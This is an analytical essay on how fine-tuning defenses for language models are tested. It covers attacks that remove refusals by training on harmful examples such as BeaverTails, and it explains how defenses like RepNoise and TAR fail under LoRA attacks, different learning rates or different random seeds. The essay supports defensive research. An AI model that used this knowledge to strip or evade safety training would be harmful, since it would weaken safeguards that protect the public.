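# Testing fine-tuning defenses on familiar harmful prompts: what the scores show about unseen kinds of harm

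## How a fine-tuning defense is tested and where the harmful prompts come from

In a harmful fine-tuning attack, someone further trains a safety-trained language model on harmful examples so that it answers requests it used to refuse. A language model first learns to produce text from a very large body of writing. Developers who want to offer it as an assistant then give it safety training, which teaches it to follow instructions but decline some, such as requests for help with fraud. Fine-tuning is any later, much smaller round of training on chosen examples. Businesses use it to adapt a model to their own work, but it can also remove the model's refusals.

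Fine-tuning on very little data can make a safety-trained model answer harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful questions with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. The share of the model's answers to 330 harmful requests that received the worst possible mark rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had released openly, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after 10 examples and to 80.3% after 50. Ordinary data also made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe. One pass through Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, raised its share from 5.5% to 31.8%.

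Fine-tuning defenses are meant to preserve a model's refusals, or at least make them harder to remove. To test a defense, testers act as the attacker by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples and then asking it harmful questions. The examples and questions tend to come from a handful of public datasets, and often from the same one.

### Two settings for the attack

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a setting in which a company sells fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads a dataset in which a share *p* of the examples is harmful and the rest belong to the customer's ordinary task. The company trains its model on the upload and runs the result on its own servers. The customer controls only the data, while the company chooses the training algorithm and its settings and may filter the upload. Some customers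 may poison the data on purpose to get the company into trouble over what its servers produce, but Huang and colleagues think customers more often upload harmful material without noticing it. Repeating the whole safety training after every job would cost too much and could spoil the customization the customer wanted.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, deal with the other setting, in which the attacker holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This happens whenever a developer releases a model openly, and it can also happen through theft. The developer can't control what the attacker does next, so any protection must already be in the weights. The attacker chooses the data, the number of training steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Rosati and colleagues count an attack as successful once a safety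 metric passes a threshold set by the defender. They count a defense as viable if passing that threshold takes more training than the attacker has the time and money for, so a defense doesn't have to make an attack impossible.

The difference in control matters when reading scores. In their demonstration of the service setting, Huang and colleagues chose a low learning rate, partly because they had observed that fine-tuning at this rate does not make the model much more harmful. A company can set the learning rate for its customers, but not for someone who has downloaded the weights.

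### One test, step by step

The experiments of Rosati and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-chat follow the usual order.

The defender first builds the protection using defense data, harmful examples set aside for this purpose. The RepNoise method trains the model to maintain its performance on harmless text while making harmful text less likely and pushing the model's internal activations on harmful text toward random noise, to leave less for later training to recover.

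The researchers then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, at three learning rates. The pairs came from BeaverTails, a large public dataset that Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced. A test of the service setting would mix harmful pairs into the data for a harmless task. Huang and colleagues, for instance, used 1,000 examples in all, some from BeaverTails and the rest from SST2, a text-classification dataset.

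The researchers then give the attacked model the test prompts and collect its answers. A judge, which may be a small classifier or a large language model, scores each answer for harmfulness. Rosati and colleagues used a classifier itself trained on BeaverTails and averaged its outputs, so their harmful score is a mean between 0 and 1.

The last step is to run the same attack on the undefended model, because the defended model's score alone doesn't show how much difference the defense made. Here are some of the results, with the weakest attack in the middle column and the strongest on the right.

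| Model | Before the attack | 1,000 pairs, lowest learning rate | 10,000 pairs, highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Additional safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

All four models look equally safe before they are attacked. After the weak attack, the model given additional safety training (10,000 BeaverTails questions with refusals as answers) was less safe than the model with no defense. Security Vectors, which requires the defender to control the fine-tuning, did slightly better than RepNoise under the weak attack but worse under the strong one, where it gave little protection.

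As a control, the same experiment included a network with random weights, which had never learned any language. After training on 10,000 pairs at the lowest learning rate, it reached 0.86, the highest score in the comparison. Rosati and colleagues attribute this to the network mimicking the harmful text in the dataset. Such a network is unlikely to help anyone commit a crime, so a high score is good evidence that answers resemble harmful ones but weaker evidence that they would be useful.

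A full test also checks that the defense has not ruined the model. In the service setting, this means measuring accuracy on the customer's task. For open weights, Rosati and colleagues ask that the defended model keep its general abilities and remain about as easy for others to train on harmless work as it was before.

### The harmful score

Whatever the judge, the calculation has the same form. For test prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, an attacked model *M* and a judge *J*,

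$$
\text{harmful score}(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(x_i, M(x_i)\big)
$$

where *M(x)* is the model's answer to the prompt *x*. If the judge returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the score is the share of harmful answers. Many papers call this share the attack success rate. If the judge returns a grade, the score is a mean. The benefit of a defense is the score of the undefended model minus the score of the defended one, after the same attack and on the same prompts.

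Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the developer's usage policy, the request, the answer and a set of scoring rules, and asked it to grade the answer from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model does all that the user asked). They report both the mean grade, which they call the harmfulness score, and the share of answers graded 5, which they call the harmfulness rate. One can't be converted into the other, because models with nearly the same rate can have different means. Llama-2-7b-Chat had a rate of 50.0% and a mean of 3.58 after fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate of 49.1% and a mean of 3.08 after fine-tuning on 10 innocent-looking dialogues that taught it to obey.

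The choice of judge can matter far more. Qi and colleagues ran five judges over the answers of one and the same attacked model, GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on 100 harmful examples:

| Judge | Share of answers marked harmful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, grade 5 | 91.8% |
| Search for stock phrases of refusal | 90.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 10.3% |
| Detoxify | 2.7% |
| Perspective API | 1.8% |

The three tools at the bottom mainly detect toxic or explicit language, so they can miss a polite, competent answer to a request for malicious code. The phrase search gives a total close to GPT-4's, but they classify some individual answers differently because a model can fail to help without using any of the stock phrases. Harmful scores from two papers are therefore comparable only when both papers use the same judge and the same list of prompts.

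### Three sets and two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

The test involves three sets of harmful material: the defense data, the attack data and the test prompts. One set is in-distribution relative to another when both come from the same source by the same process. It is out-of-distribution when the two differ in source, format or harm category. Papers on fine-tuning defenses may use these terms for either of two comparisons, so the reader needs to know which sets are being compared.

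| What is new | Sets under comparison | What the test can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Attack data against defense data | Whether the protection holds when the attacker trains on material the defender did not use |
| The test | Test prompts against attack data | Whether the harm learned in the attack extends to requests unlike those in the attack data |

In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) built their defense with harmful answers from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset to avoid contamination. They attacked it with the unsafe pairs from the smaller BeaverTails release and tested it with 700 prompts from the BeaverTails evaluation set. The attack data was therefore out-of-distribution for the defense, but the test prompts were in-distribution for the attack because both came from the BeaverTails project.

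Comparison with the undefended model is even more important when the test prompts are new. If the undefended model still refuses most requests of some other kind after an attack with BeaverTails, the defended model's refusals of those requests don't show that the defense works, because there was little damage to prevent.

Within either comparison the distance can be small or large. Five steps cover most of the experiments in this field:

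1. The same question appears in both sets. This is question overlap, and it can occur even when the paired answers differ.
2. The questions are new but come from the same dataset. Huang and colleagues insist that the harmful examples behind the defense must differ from those in the attack, since a defense that has already seen the attack data would be meaningless. The generalization condition of Rosati and colleagues is of the same order: the defender uses one part of a harmful dataset, the attacker another, and the two parts have no example in common.
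3. The questions belong to a harm category that the researcher has withheld. All pairs about animal abuse, for example, might stay out of the defense data and turn up only in the attack. The people who wrote the questions and the model that wrote the answers remain the same.
4. The questions come from a different dataset, with other authors, another format or other categories.
5. The task itself changes. Besides harmful question-answering, Rosati and colleagues ran attacks with 351 examples that train a model to continue a passage in highly toxic language, and they scored the results with the Perspective API.

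The order is rough, and step 4 is the least reliable of the five. Ji, Hong and colleagues call their dataset in *PKU-SafeRLHF* a sibling project of BeaverTails. It has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs, with answers from Llama-family models, and uses 19 harm categories where BeaverTails uses 14. If a defense is built on one of these datasets and attacked with the other, the dataset has changed, but the difference may well be smaller than between two distant categories within BeaverTails.

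Step 5 is limited because a fine-tuning defense can only preserve refusals that the starting model already makes. Rosati and colleagues also tried malicious code as a task but dropped it because their starting models did not refuse such requests.

### BeaverTails

Ji and colleagues at Peking University built BeaverTails to help train safer models, with separate human judgments of harmlessness and helpfulness. They did not design it for fine-tuning attacks, but more than half of its question-answer pairs are unsafe and each pair is labeled with the kind of harm, so the dataset also suits anyone who needs many harmful training examples. They foresaw this use and condemned it.

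The dataset has two releases. The smaller has 30,207 question-answer pairs on 7,774 different questions, and annotators marked 57.3% of the pairs (about 17,300) unsafe. The larger has 99,734 different pairs on 16,851 different questions. Its size is usually given as 333,963 pairs, but that figure counts annotations, and each pair went to 3.34 annotators on average. The larger release has about six answers per question, so two different pairs can easily share a question.

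Most of the wording comes from people trying to provoke a chatbot. Ji and colleagues started with more than 28,000 prompts from two older collections. One is the red-team dataset of the AI company Anthropic, a record of conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a model. The other is Safety-Prompts, from a study of Chinese language models. Ji and colleagues kept the opening question of each conversation and added context where the question was too short to make sense on its own. The prompts average about 14 words.

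For the smaller release, Ji and colleagues had Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, write several answers to each question at a setting that favors variety. The answers average 61 words. An attacker who trains on them teaches the target model to reply briefly and in the style of a weak model from 2023. An attacker who wanted long technical instructions would probably choose other data.

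A team of 70 annotators then judged each question together with its answer. A pair counts as safe if the answer defuses a vicious question. Annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.7% of the time in the larger release, so a second annotator would have labeled a fair number of the "harmful" examples safe. A pair can have several of the 14 category labels. The categories vary widely in size, and Ji and colleagues list child abuse and animal abuse among those with too few examples.

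For their own safety check, they used 140 prompts, ten from each category. An and colleagues used 700 prompts from BeaverTails-Evaluation, a set that is separate from both releases and contains questions without answers. Some of these questions may still appear in the training files.

### HEx-PHI and AdvBench

Qi and colleagues measured the effects of their attacks with a set of 330 requests now called HEx-PHI. They drew 11 areas of prohibited use from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta and collected 30 requests for each. They left out legal advice, medical advice and high-risk government decisions, which OpenAI's policy restricted at the time, because the models mostly complied with such requests anyway. In 2026, An and colleagues still describe the set as 330 prompts in 11 categories.

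The requests in HEx-PHI come from several sources. Qi and colleagues searched Anthropic's red-team dataset by hand and rewrote prompts so that a single message would call for a harmful reply. They added prompts from AdvBench and filled the gaps with requests written by language models, including a GPT-3.5 that they had jailbroken by fine-tuning. The examples for their main attack also came from the red-team dataset, though they made sure that these did not overlap with the test prompts. BeaverTails draws on the same dataset, so moving from BeaverTails to HEx-PHI changes the selection, phrasing and categories of the prompts, but part of the source material stays the same.

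HEx-PHI has no harmful answers to train on, so a study that reports an attack "on HEx-PHI" needs attack data from elsewhere. An and colleagues trained on PureBad, a set of 100 harmful examples, and used HEx-PHI's questions only to test the model afterward.

AdvBench is older and was designed to measure jailbreaks, which are manipulated prompts that get a model to comply without any change to its weights. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced it with two parts: 500 harmful strings, which the attacker tries to make the model output word for word, and 500 harmful behaviors written as instructions, where any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. The instructions are useful for fine-tuning studies. The researchers wrote 50 of them and gave these, five at a time, to a model without safety training, which produced ten new ones per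 round. A set made this way is likely to repeat themes and phrasing.

AdvBench's instructions are also blunt, and safety-trained models easily recognize them as harmful. When asked plainly, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them and Claude 2 with none. This suits jailbreak studies, which need a model that refuses at the outset, but it makes AdvBench a lenient test after fine-tuning. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that some fine-tuned models behaved safely on AdvBench but still answered other harmful requests. The paper therefore introduces DirectHarm4, a set of 100 direct requests in each of four categories. The researchers chose these four from about ten because they drew harmful answers most easily. This makes DirectHarm4 a harsh test, and its scores are a poor guide to how a model handles the average harmful request.

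### Categories that do not match

BeaverTails and HEx-PHI both cover hate and violence, child abuse, sexual content, privacy and fraud, under slightly different labels. BeaverTails has labels for drugs, weapons and self-harm, which HEx-PHI includes under physical harm. Other areas have a label in only one of the two.

| Area | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | No label | Malware |
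| Personal financial advice | No label | Tailored financial advice |
| Political campaigning | No label; the nearest is controversial topics and politics | Political campaigning |
| Cruelty to animals | Animal abuse | No label |
| Stereotypes and unfair treatment | Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | No label; the nearest is hate, harassment and violence |
| Lying, cheating and similar conduct | Non-violent unethical behavior | No label; the nearest is fraud and deception |

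Malware is the most interesting gap, because HEx-PHI has a category for it and BeaverTails does not. Researchers could build a defense and run the attack with BeaverTails, then test the model on HEx-PHI's malware prompts, but this may not test an unseen kind of harm. The guide that Ji and colleagues gave their annotators puts hacking under financial and property crime, along with money laundering and car theft. A model trained on BeaverTails may therefore have seen questions about breaking into computers, and finding out how many would require searching the questions themselves. PKU-SafeRLHF has a cybercrime label, so the malware prompts are not a new category for a defense built on that dataset.

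## The case for and against testing on familiar prompts

Many researchers use BeaverTails to build a defense, to attack it and to test it. There are good reasons to do this and good reasons to distrust the results, but the two sides often have different comparisons in mind. Supporters of familiar prompts mainly argue from how close the test prompts are to the attack data, while critics mainly argue from how close the attack data is to the defense data.

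### What a familiar test can detect

Fine-tuning on harmful examples should change a model most on requests that resemble those examples, so similar test prompts should show the attack's effect most clearly. A defended model that still refuses them has resisted at least some of that effect. If it refuses very different requests, the attack may have been too weak to change its responses to them even without the defense.

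The smaller an attack's effect on the undefended model, the harder it is to tell whether a defense works. Suppose an attack raises the model's share of harmful answers from 5% to 7% on a set of 300 prompts. A perfect defense would then score only two percentage points better than a useless one, about the standard error of the difference. If the attack raises the share to 73% instead, the gap is 68 points and easy to detect.

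Rosati and colleagues met this problem when they designed their attacks. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 100 BeaverTails examples, using settings that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had used to break the same model, but the mean harmful score rose only from 0.04 to 0.06. They suggest that the difference in data may explain the small rise. The learning rate also mattered a great deal. At a rate of 0.00001, the undefended model scored 0.03 after the attack and the RepNoise model 0.01, so a tester who stopped there would have called both safe, even with familiar prompts. At 0.00002 the scores were 0.14 and 0.16, and at 0.00004 the undefended model reached 0.72.

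Some evidence suggests that an attack's effect extends beyond the examples used in it. Huang and colleagues tracked Llama-2-7B's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, during fine-tuning on harmful data. The loss fell on both the training examples and harmful examples the model had not seen. This supports half of the argument by showing that the damage spreads to new examples, but a single held-out set can't show whether the damage weakens as examples become less similar to the training data.

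Researchers can also address this argument simply by testing the undefended model on the unfamiliar prompts as well. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TOKEN BUNCHER*, attacked undefended models with BeaverTails data and saw large rises in harmful answers to prompts from two other collections. When harmful answers rise like this, the unfamiliar prompts are sensitive enough to detect the attack's effect. The argument is therefore a better reason to report the undefended model's score on every set of prompts than to use only familiar ones.

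### Comparability, cost and caution

A shared dataset lets researchers compare a new defense with older ones. Huang and colleagues compiled a table of 27 defenses in 2024. Nine of the defenses use BeaverTails as a source of harmful data, and no other dataset appears more than four times.

Cost also matters. Huang and colleagues list BeaverTails' moderation model as free, while HarmBench and DecodingTrust, two other safety benchmarks, require paid access to GPT-4. Rosati and colleagues put the price of having GPT-4 judge one model's answers at about $25. Their main comparison scores nine models before the attack and after each of six attacks, so GPT-4 would have to judge 63 sets of answers, at a cost of nearly $1,600 for one table. Rosati and colleagues used a small classifier instead. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those of a GPT-based judge on answers from three models (1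 would mean that both ranked the answers in the same order).

That classifier was trained on human labels of BeaverTails pairs. If a researcher switches to prompts from another dataset, no one has checked the classifier against human judgments on that material, so a change in the score could come from the model or from the classifier. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) therefore recommends measures that others have validated for the domain being tested over generic measures of harm.

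The same paper, an earlier work from Rosati's group, gives a safety reason for using existing data. Datasets for harms such as fraud are hard to find, and building new ones could help attackers. The paper lists relying on public datasets as one of several ways to reduce this risk. But it also calls for tests on many more types of harm, so it offers little support for using BeaverTails alone.

### The immunization conditions

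*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also defines what a successful defense has to do. It calls a model immunized against training on a harmful dataset if the model meets four conditions, the last of them optional:

- Resistance: the harmful score stays at or below a threshold φ that the defender sets. Strong resistance means that no amount of training on the harmful data pushes the score past φ. Weak resistance means that doing so takes more steps than the attacker can afford.
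- Stability: the model does about as well on harmless tasks as it did before the defense.
- Generalization: the resistance extends to harmful examples that the defender did not use.
- Trainability: the model learns new harmless tasks in about as many steps as an undefended model.

Generalization is the condition at issue here. Take two parts of a harmful dataset with no example in common:

$$
D_{\text{harm}},\; D'_{\text{harm}} \subset D_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad D_{\text{harm}} \cap D'_{\text{harm}} = \varnothing
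$$

The defender builds the model *M*\* from the first part alone, and the attacker trains it on the second. Combined with weak resistance, the condition requires that

$$
f\big(M^{*}_{t},\, D'_{\text{harm}}\big) \le \varphi \quad \text{for every } t \le T
$$

where *f* is the harmful score, *t* the number of training steps and *T* the number the attacker can afford.

How much this requires depends on what counts as the harmful dataset. If it is BeaverTails, splitting it randomly in half is enough for a test. But the dataset could also be everything the defender considers harmful, in which case the defender might have toxic comments while the attacker trains on answers to criminal questions. The 2024 paper calls the first case in-domain generalization and the second cross-domain generalization, and leaves open how much cross-domain generalization anyone can realistically expect. The RepNoise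 paper keeps the formula but drops this distinction.

Whether a defense passes also depends on the threshold. The 2024 paper suggests using the harmful score of the original safety-trained model before any attack. A looser threshold requires only that the defended model end up less harmful than the attacked undefended one, but the paper does not consider this a real defense. On the strict threshold, RepNoise narrowly fails even on familiar data, with scores of 0.08 to 0.13 after the six main attacks, compared with 0.05 before them.

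In their abstract, Rosati and colleagues limit their claim about RepNoise to harmful data from the same distribution as the attack set. They report that RepNoise failed against attacks using data from other distributions, and they call weak performance outside the domain "an expected limitation of current neural methods". They conclude that defenders must collect examples from every domain they want to block.

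The theory behind RepNoise gives a reason to expect this. It treats fine-tuning as a path from the model's starting weights to weights that fit some dataset *D*. According to the paper's main theorem, this path is least likely when the starting weights minimize *I(X; Z)*, the information that the model's internal activations *Z* carry about its inputs *X*. But those inputs are drawn from *D*, so the theorem gives no guarantee about text from anywhere else.

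Other defenses are designed to slow harmful training by shaping the loss surface, which gives the model's loss for every setting of its weights. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that making this surface badly curved is not enough, because the loss can still fall fast if the surface is steep near the released weights. Its method is therefore also designed to create flat regions there. This approach also depends on the data, since a different harmful dataset gives a different surface.

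### The attacker chooses the data

Critics can accept all of this and still object that defenders need more than this limited claim. Whoever downloads a model picks the training data after the defender has finished. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* describes it as very unlikely that the defender will have the attacker's samples. Rosati and colleagues even doubt that defenders will have samples that overlap much in distribution with the attacker's, and they write that this limits the effectiveness of their method. This is hard to reconcile with an appendix to the same paper, where they say that failure outside the domain is not a major limitation.

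The main RepNoise results, which are also the best known, come from even more favorable conditions. The attack used the same samples that the defense was built on, which the paper describes as the best case for the defender. Results differed little when the attack used separate samples from the same dataset.

Feng and colleagues assume only that the defender's harmful questions are similar to the attacker's, not identical. Their first attempt at a defense shows that even this difference can weaken protection. They were defending against reinforcement learning, in which the attacker lets the model write several answers to a question and rewards the more harmful ones. The defense trained the model to answer the defender's harmful questions in a nearly fixed way, which should leave the attacker no differences between answers to reward. But a fraction of the answers to the attacker's questions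 still earned rewards, and training made such answers more common. Feng and colleagues concluded that the protection had not carried over to all of the attacker's data and built a stronger method.

### Averages and worst cases

A customer who uploads harmful examples by accident is not looking for a gap in the defense, but an attacker is. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, treat these as two different problems. Average-case safety asks whether an ordinary user is likely to remove the safeguards by mistake. Worst-case security asks whether any adversary can remove them. If *A* is the set of attacks within reach and *s(a)* is the harmful score after attack *a*, the two standards are

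$$
\underset{a \in A}{\text{mean}}\; s(a) \le \varphi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{a \in A}\; s(a) \le \varphi
$$

where the mean weights each attack by how often it occurs. RepNoise aims at the second standard, as do most defenses for open weights, because one working attack is all that an adversary needs.

An average score can hide an attack that succeeds. Qi, Wei and colleagues give the example of TAR, a defense meant to keep a model from regaining knowledge useful for making weapons. Its developers tried 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same biology dataset with different settings, and put the mean result in their main table. The two attacks that succeeded used LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. For example, if 26 attacks left a harmful score of 0.05 and two pushed it to 0.75, the mean would be 0.10, and the defense would look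 successful.

Under the worst-case standard, a defense can claim protection against only certain attacks, provided that its developers say which ones and test that range thoroughly. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare such a claim to a safe's TL-15 rating, which certifies that the safe will hold for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools. They count the dataset among the things that a developer must either vary in testing or specify in the claim. They also accept that protection against accidental damage is worth having, even if a determined attacker can get past it.

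By this standard, Rosati and colleagues were right to state their limits, but it is still unclear whether RepNoise works within those limits. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the original BeaverTails attacks with the original code, changing only the random order of the training examples in each of five runs. At the two higher learning rates, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. The worst run is the right measure of the defense because an attacker can repeat the attack as often as the budget allows.

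### Tuning to one dataset

Feng and colleagues attacked with BeaverTails but took their test prompts from elsewhere. They give overfitting as their reason for moving away from the BeaverTails test set, which they call fully in-distribution. A model can overfit by learning features peculiar to its training examples. Researchers can also overfit to test prompts without training on them, by trying many versions of a method and keeping the one that scores best.

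The development of RepNoise shows how much room there is to tune a defense to known data. Rosati and colleagues searched over five values for one weight in its training objective, six for the other, seven learning rates and three lengths of training, which make 630 possible combinations. They set one of the weights to 0.001 for BeaverTails but to 4 for toxic text. A defender who doesn't know which data an attacker will use can't choose between such settings by testing on it.

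Chance also plays a large part. At the highest of the main learning rates, RepNoise withstood three passes through the attack data with one random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) but failed after one pass with another. A search of this size on one dataset makes a good score there weaker evidence about other data, though none of this proves that the settings fit BeaverTails too closely. The same selection may occur across the field if methods that do well on BeaverTails are more likely to be published.

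### What a pass and a failure establish

Familiar attacks are a subset of the attacks within an adversary's reach. If *A*₀ is that subset, then

$$
\max_{a \in A_0} s(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} s(a)
$$

so a test on familiar data can only set a lower limit on the worst case. A high score there is enough to refute a general claim of protection. A low score can't establish one, however many familiar attacks the defense survives.

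Qi, Wei and colleagues found such a failure in RepNoise. They drew 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions from the BeaverTails project, with no overlap between the two sets or with the defense data. After attacks at three learning rates, the RepNoise model did not differ significantly from the undefended one. Separating the sets probably didn't cause the failure, because the team's own training code had already broken the defense on the original data. Huang and colleagues note that this work's claims about RepNoise and TAR have become very controversial among researchers.

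Failing a test on familiar prompts doesn't necessarily mean that a defense would fail on other kinds of harm. Huang and colleagues write that a defense could either make the harmful examples impossible to learn or let the model learn them but keep that from affecting its answers to other harmful questions. The second kind of defense would do badly on prompts very close to the attack data even if it protected most of the model's other answers. The table assumes that the test prompts resemble the attack data.

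| Attack data | Defended model | Undefended model | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the defender | Low score | High score | The defense resists this data at the settings tested |
| Familiar to the defender | High score | High score | A general claim of protection is false |
| New to the defender | Low score | High score | The protection extends to this data as well |
| New to the defender | High score | High score | The defense does not cover this data, though a narrower claim may hold |
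| Either | Low score | Low score | The attack was too weak to test the defense |

Much of the dispute disappears once the test prompts follow the attack data. A researcher can attack with data that the defender never had, test with new questions of the same kind and run the undefended model alongside. This gives the attack its best chance to show and also respects the attacker's freedom to choose. It costs more than a BeaverTails test, and whether the extra work is necessary depends on four questions of fact:

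1. Do the defense data, the attack data and the test prompts share questions? If they do, a low score may not even show resistance to new questions from the same dataset.
2. Does protection survive an attack with other data? If it usually does, a familiar test is a cheap and reasonable substitute for a broader one.
3. Do scores change when only the test prompts change? If the undefended model's score falls sharply on unfamiliar prompts, the case for familiar ones is stronger. If the defended model's advantage shrinks while the undefended model stays harmful, that suggests overfitting.
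4. Does harmful compliance have one mechanism or many? If a single mechanism governs refusals of every kind, protecting it with BeaverTails should help against fraud and malware alike. If there are many, an average over harm categories can hide the one an attacker wants.

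## Questions that appear in more than one set

Qi, Wei and colleagues inspected the released RepNoise data and found that 75.3% of the test set also appeared in the data used for the defense and the attack, although Rosati and colleagues write in their work on RepNoise that they always scored attacked models on unseen samples. The main comparison has 300 test questions, so about 226 of them were not new.

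### How each overlap moves the scores

If the defense data and the attack data share questions, the defender has prepared the model for questions the attacker uses, which should lower the defended model's score. The undefended model wasn't trained on the defense data, so its score stays the same. The defense therefore looks better than it would against an attacker with other questions.

Overlap between the defense data and the test prompts has a similar effect. RepNoise pairs each harmful question with a safe answer, usually a refusal, and trains the model to keep giving that answer. If the same question is also a test prompt, the defended model, unlike the undefended one, has already been trained to give a safe answer to it.

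Overlap between the attack data and the test prompts makes the test harder for the defense. The attack trains both models on harmful answers to questions that the tester will later ask, so a model can score as harmful by repeating an answer from memory. This may partly explain why even the network with random weights scored so high, since it had trained on answers to many of the test questions.

| Sets that share questions | Undefended model's score | Defended model's score | Measured benefit |
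|---|---|---|---|
| Defense data and attack data | Unchanged | Lower | Too large |
| Defense data and test prompts | Unchanged | Lower | Too large |
| Attack data and test prompts | Higher, unless already near its ceiling | Higher if the protection is weak | Too large or too small |

The main RepNoise attack reused the defense samples, so most of the test questions were also in the defense and attack sets. This overlap had opposing effects.

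Overlap alone doesn't explain RepNoise's low score. Rosati and colleagues gave the same samples to other defenses in that comparison, including gradient ascent, which trains the model to become worse at predicting harmful answers, and adversarial loss, which does the same while trying to preserve the model's performance on harmless text. After the strongest attack, both scored 0.77, slightly worse than the undefended model.

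Simple arithmetic also limits what the shared test questions could have hidden. Let *o* be the share of test questions that also appear in the other sets. The harmful score *S* is then a weighted average of the scores on shared and new questions, and since no score can be negative,

$$
S = o\,S_{\text{shared}} + (1-o)\,S_{\text{new}}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
S_{\text{new}} \le \frac{S}{1-o}
$$

RepNoise scored 0.12 after the strongest attack. Because 226 of the 300 test questions were shared (*o* = 0.753), its score on the 74 new ones can't have been above 0.49, even if it scored zero on all the shared ones. This upper limit is below the undefended model's overall score in all six main attacks, so perfect behavior on shared questions and complete failure on new ones can't alone explain the low averages. But the calculation covers only the test prompts. Neither it nor separate scores for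 the shared and new questions could show how RepNoise would have done if the attacker had used different questions.

### Why separate rows can share a question

Because many BeaverTails questions have several rows, each with a different answer, researchers who divide the rows at random get two sets with no row in common but many questions in common. If a question has *m* other rows, and each of them has a chance *q* of landing in the second set, then the chance that the question turns up there is

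$$
1-(1-q)^m
$$

The smaller release of BeaverTails has about four rows per question. If all four contain harmful answers and a researcher splits the rows in half at random, a question in one half has an 87.5% chance of appearing in the other. If 90% of the rows go into the training file, a question in the test file has a 99.9% chance of also appearing in training. The real figures will be lower, because researchers usually keep only the unsafe answers and some questions have just one.

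Repeated questions affect how to read the experiments in which Rosati and colleagues kept the attack data apart from the defense data. In one, they built the defense on 5,000 randomly selected samples and attacked with 5,000 unseen ones. RepNoise scored 0.08, 0.12 and 0.10 at the three learning rates, compared with 0.35, 0.76 and 0.74 for the undefended model. They conclude that the defender doesn't need the attacker's samples. However, they don't say that the two sets had different questions. The result shows that the defense can cope with new answers, but many of the questions may also have been in the defense data.

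Another experiment varied the amount of defense data, again with attack samples that the defense had not used. With 1,000 defense samples, RepNoise scored between 0.60 and 0.73 after five of the six attacks. With 2,500, it scored 0.12 or less after five of the six. Rosati and colleagues plausibly conclude that more data makes a better defense. But under a split by rows, a larger defense set also contains more of the attacker's questions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of overlap.

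Qi, Wei and colleagues also point out that BeaverTails contains repeated examples with conflicting safety labels, so deciding whether an example is harmful takes a majority vote. Rosati and colleagues instead relied on the individual labels, which could let examples that most annotators considered safe into all three sets. Such examples would weaken the attack on both models if they were in the attack data. They could also add questions to the test set that hardly call for a refusal, which would lower both scores.

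Poor separation has distorted results for another defense too. TAR uses one set of text that the model should forget and another that it should retain. For the first released model, the set to retain contained many biology-related examples. That model scored near 25%, the level of guessing, on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, but it scored above 45% when Qi, Wei and colleagues put the same questions in its usual chat format. TAR's developers removed the biology examples and released a second version, which no longer had this weakness but often gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions.

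### The rebuilt sets

To test RepNoise without overlap, Qi, Wei and colleagues built new sets from the BeaverTails project. For the attack data, they removed examples in RepNoise's training set from the larger release and kept the remaining ones that a majority of labels marked unsafe. Where several answers shared a question, they kept only the one that a classifier rated most harmful. This left 4,986 examples, each with a different question. For the test prompts, they took the 700 questions of BeaverTails-Evaluation and removed the one that was also in the training or attack set, leaving 699.

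They describe the removal in terms of "elements" but don't define the word. For the test prompts it must mean questions, because BeaverTails-Evaluation has no answers to compare. It probably means questions in the attack data too. The larger release has 16,851 questions, and more than half of the question-answer pairs in BeaverTails are unsafe, so removing only identical pairs would probably have left far more than 4,986 questions.

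Whether Qi, Wei and colleagues attacked with 1,000 or all 4,986 of these examples, RepNoise did not differ significantly from the undefended model. That doesn't show that RepNoise had only ever worked because of the overlap, since the team's own training code had already broken it on the original sets:

| Data | Original code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Original sets, with overlap | Low scores in some runs; at the two higher learning rates, the worst run nearly matches the undefended model | No protection |
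| Rebuilt sets, without overlap | No test | No protection |

With the new code, the defense failed whether or not the sets shared questions, so that comparison can't show any effect of overlap. Running the original code on the rebuilt sets would be informative, but that experiment is missing. If RepNoise still scored around 0.10 in some runs, overlap would have mattered little, whereas if it failed in every run, overlap would probably have contributed to the original scores.

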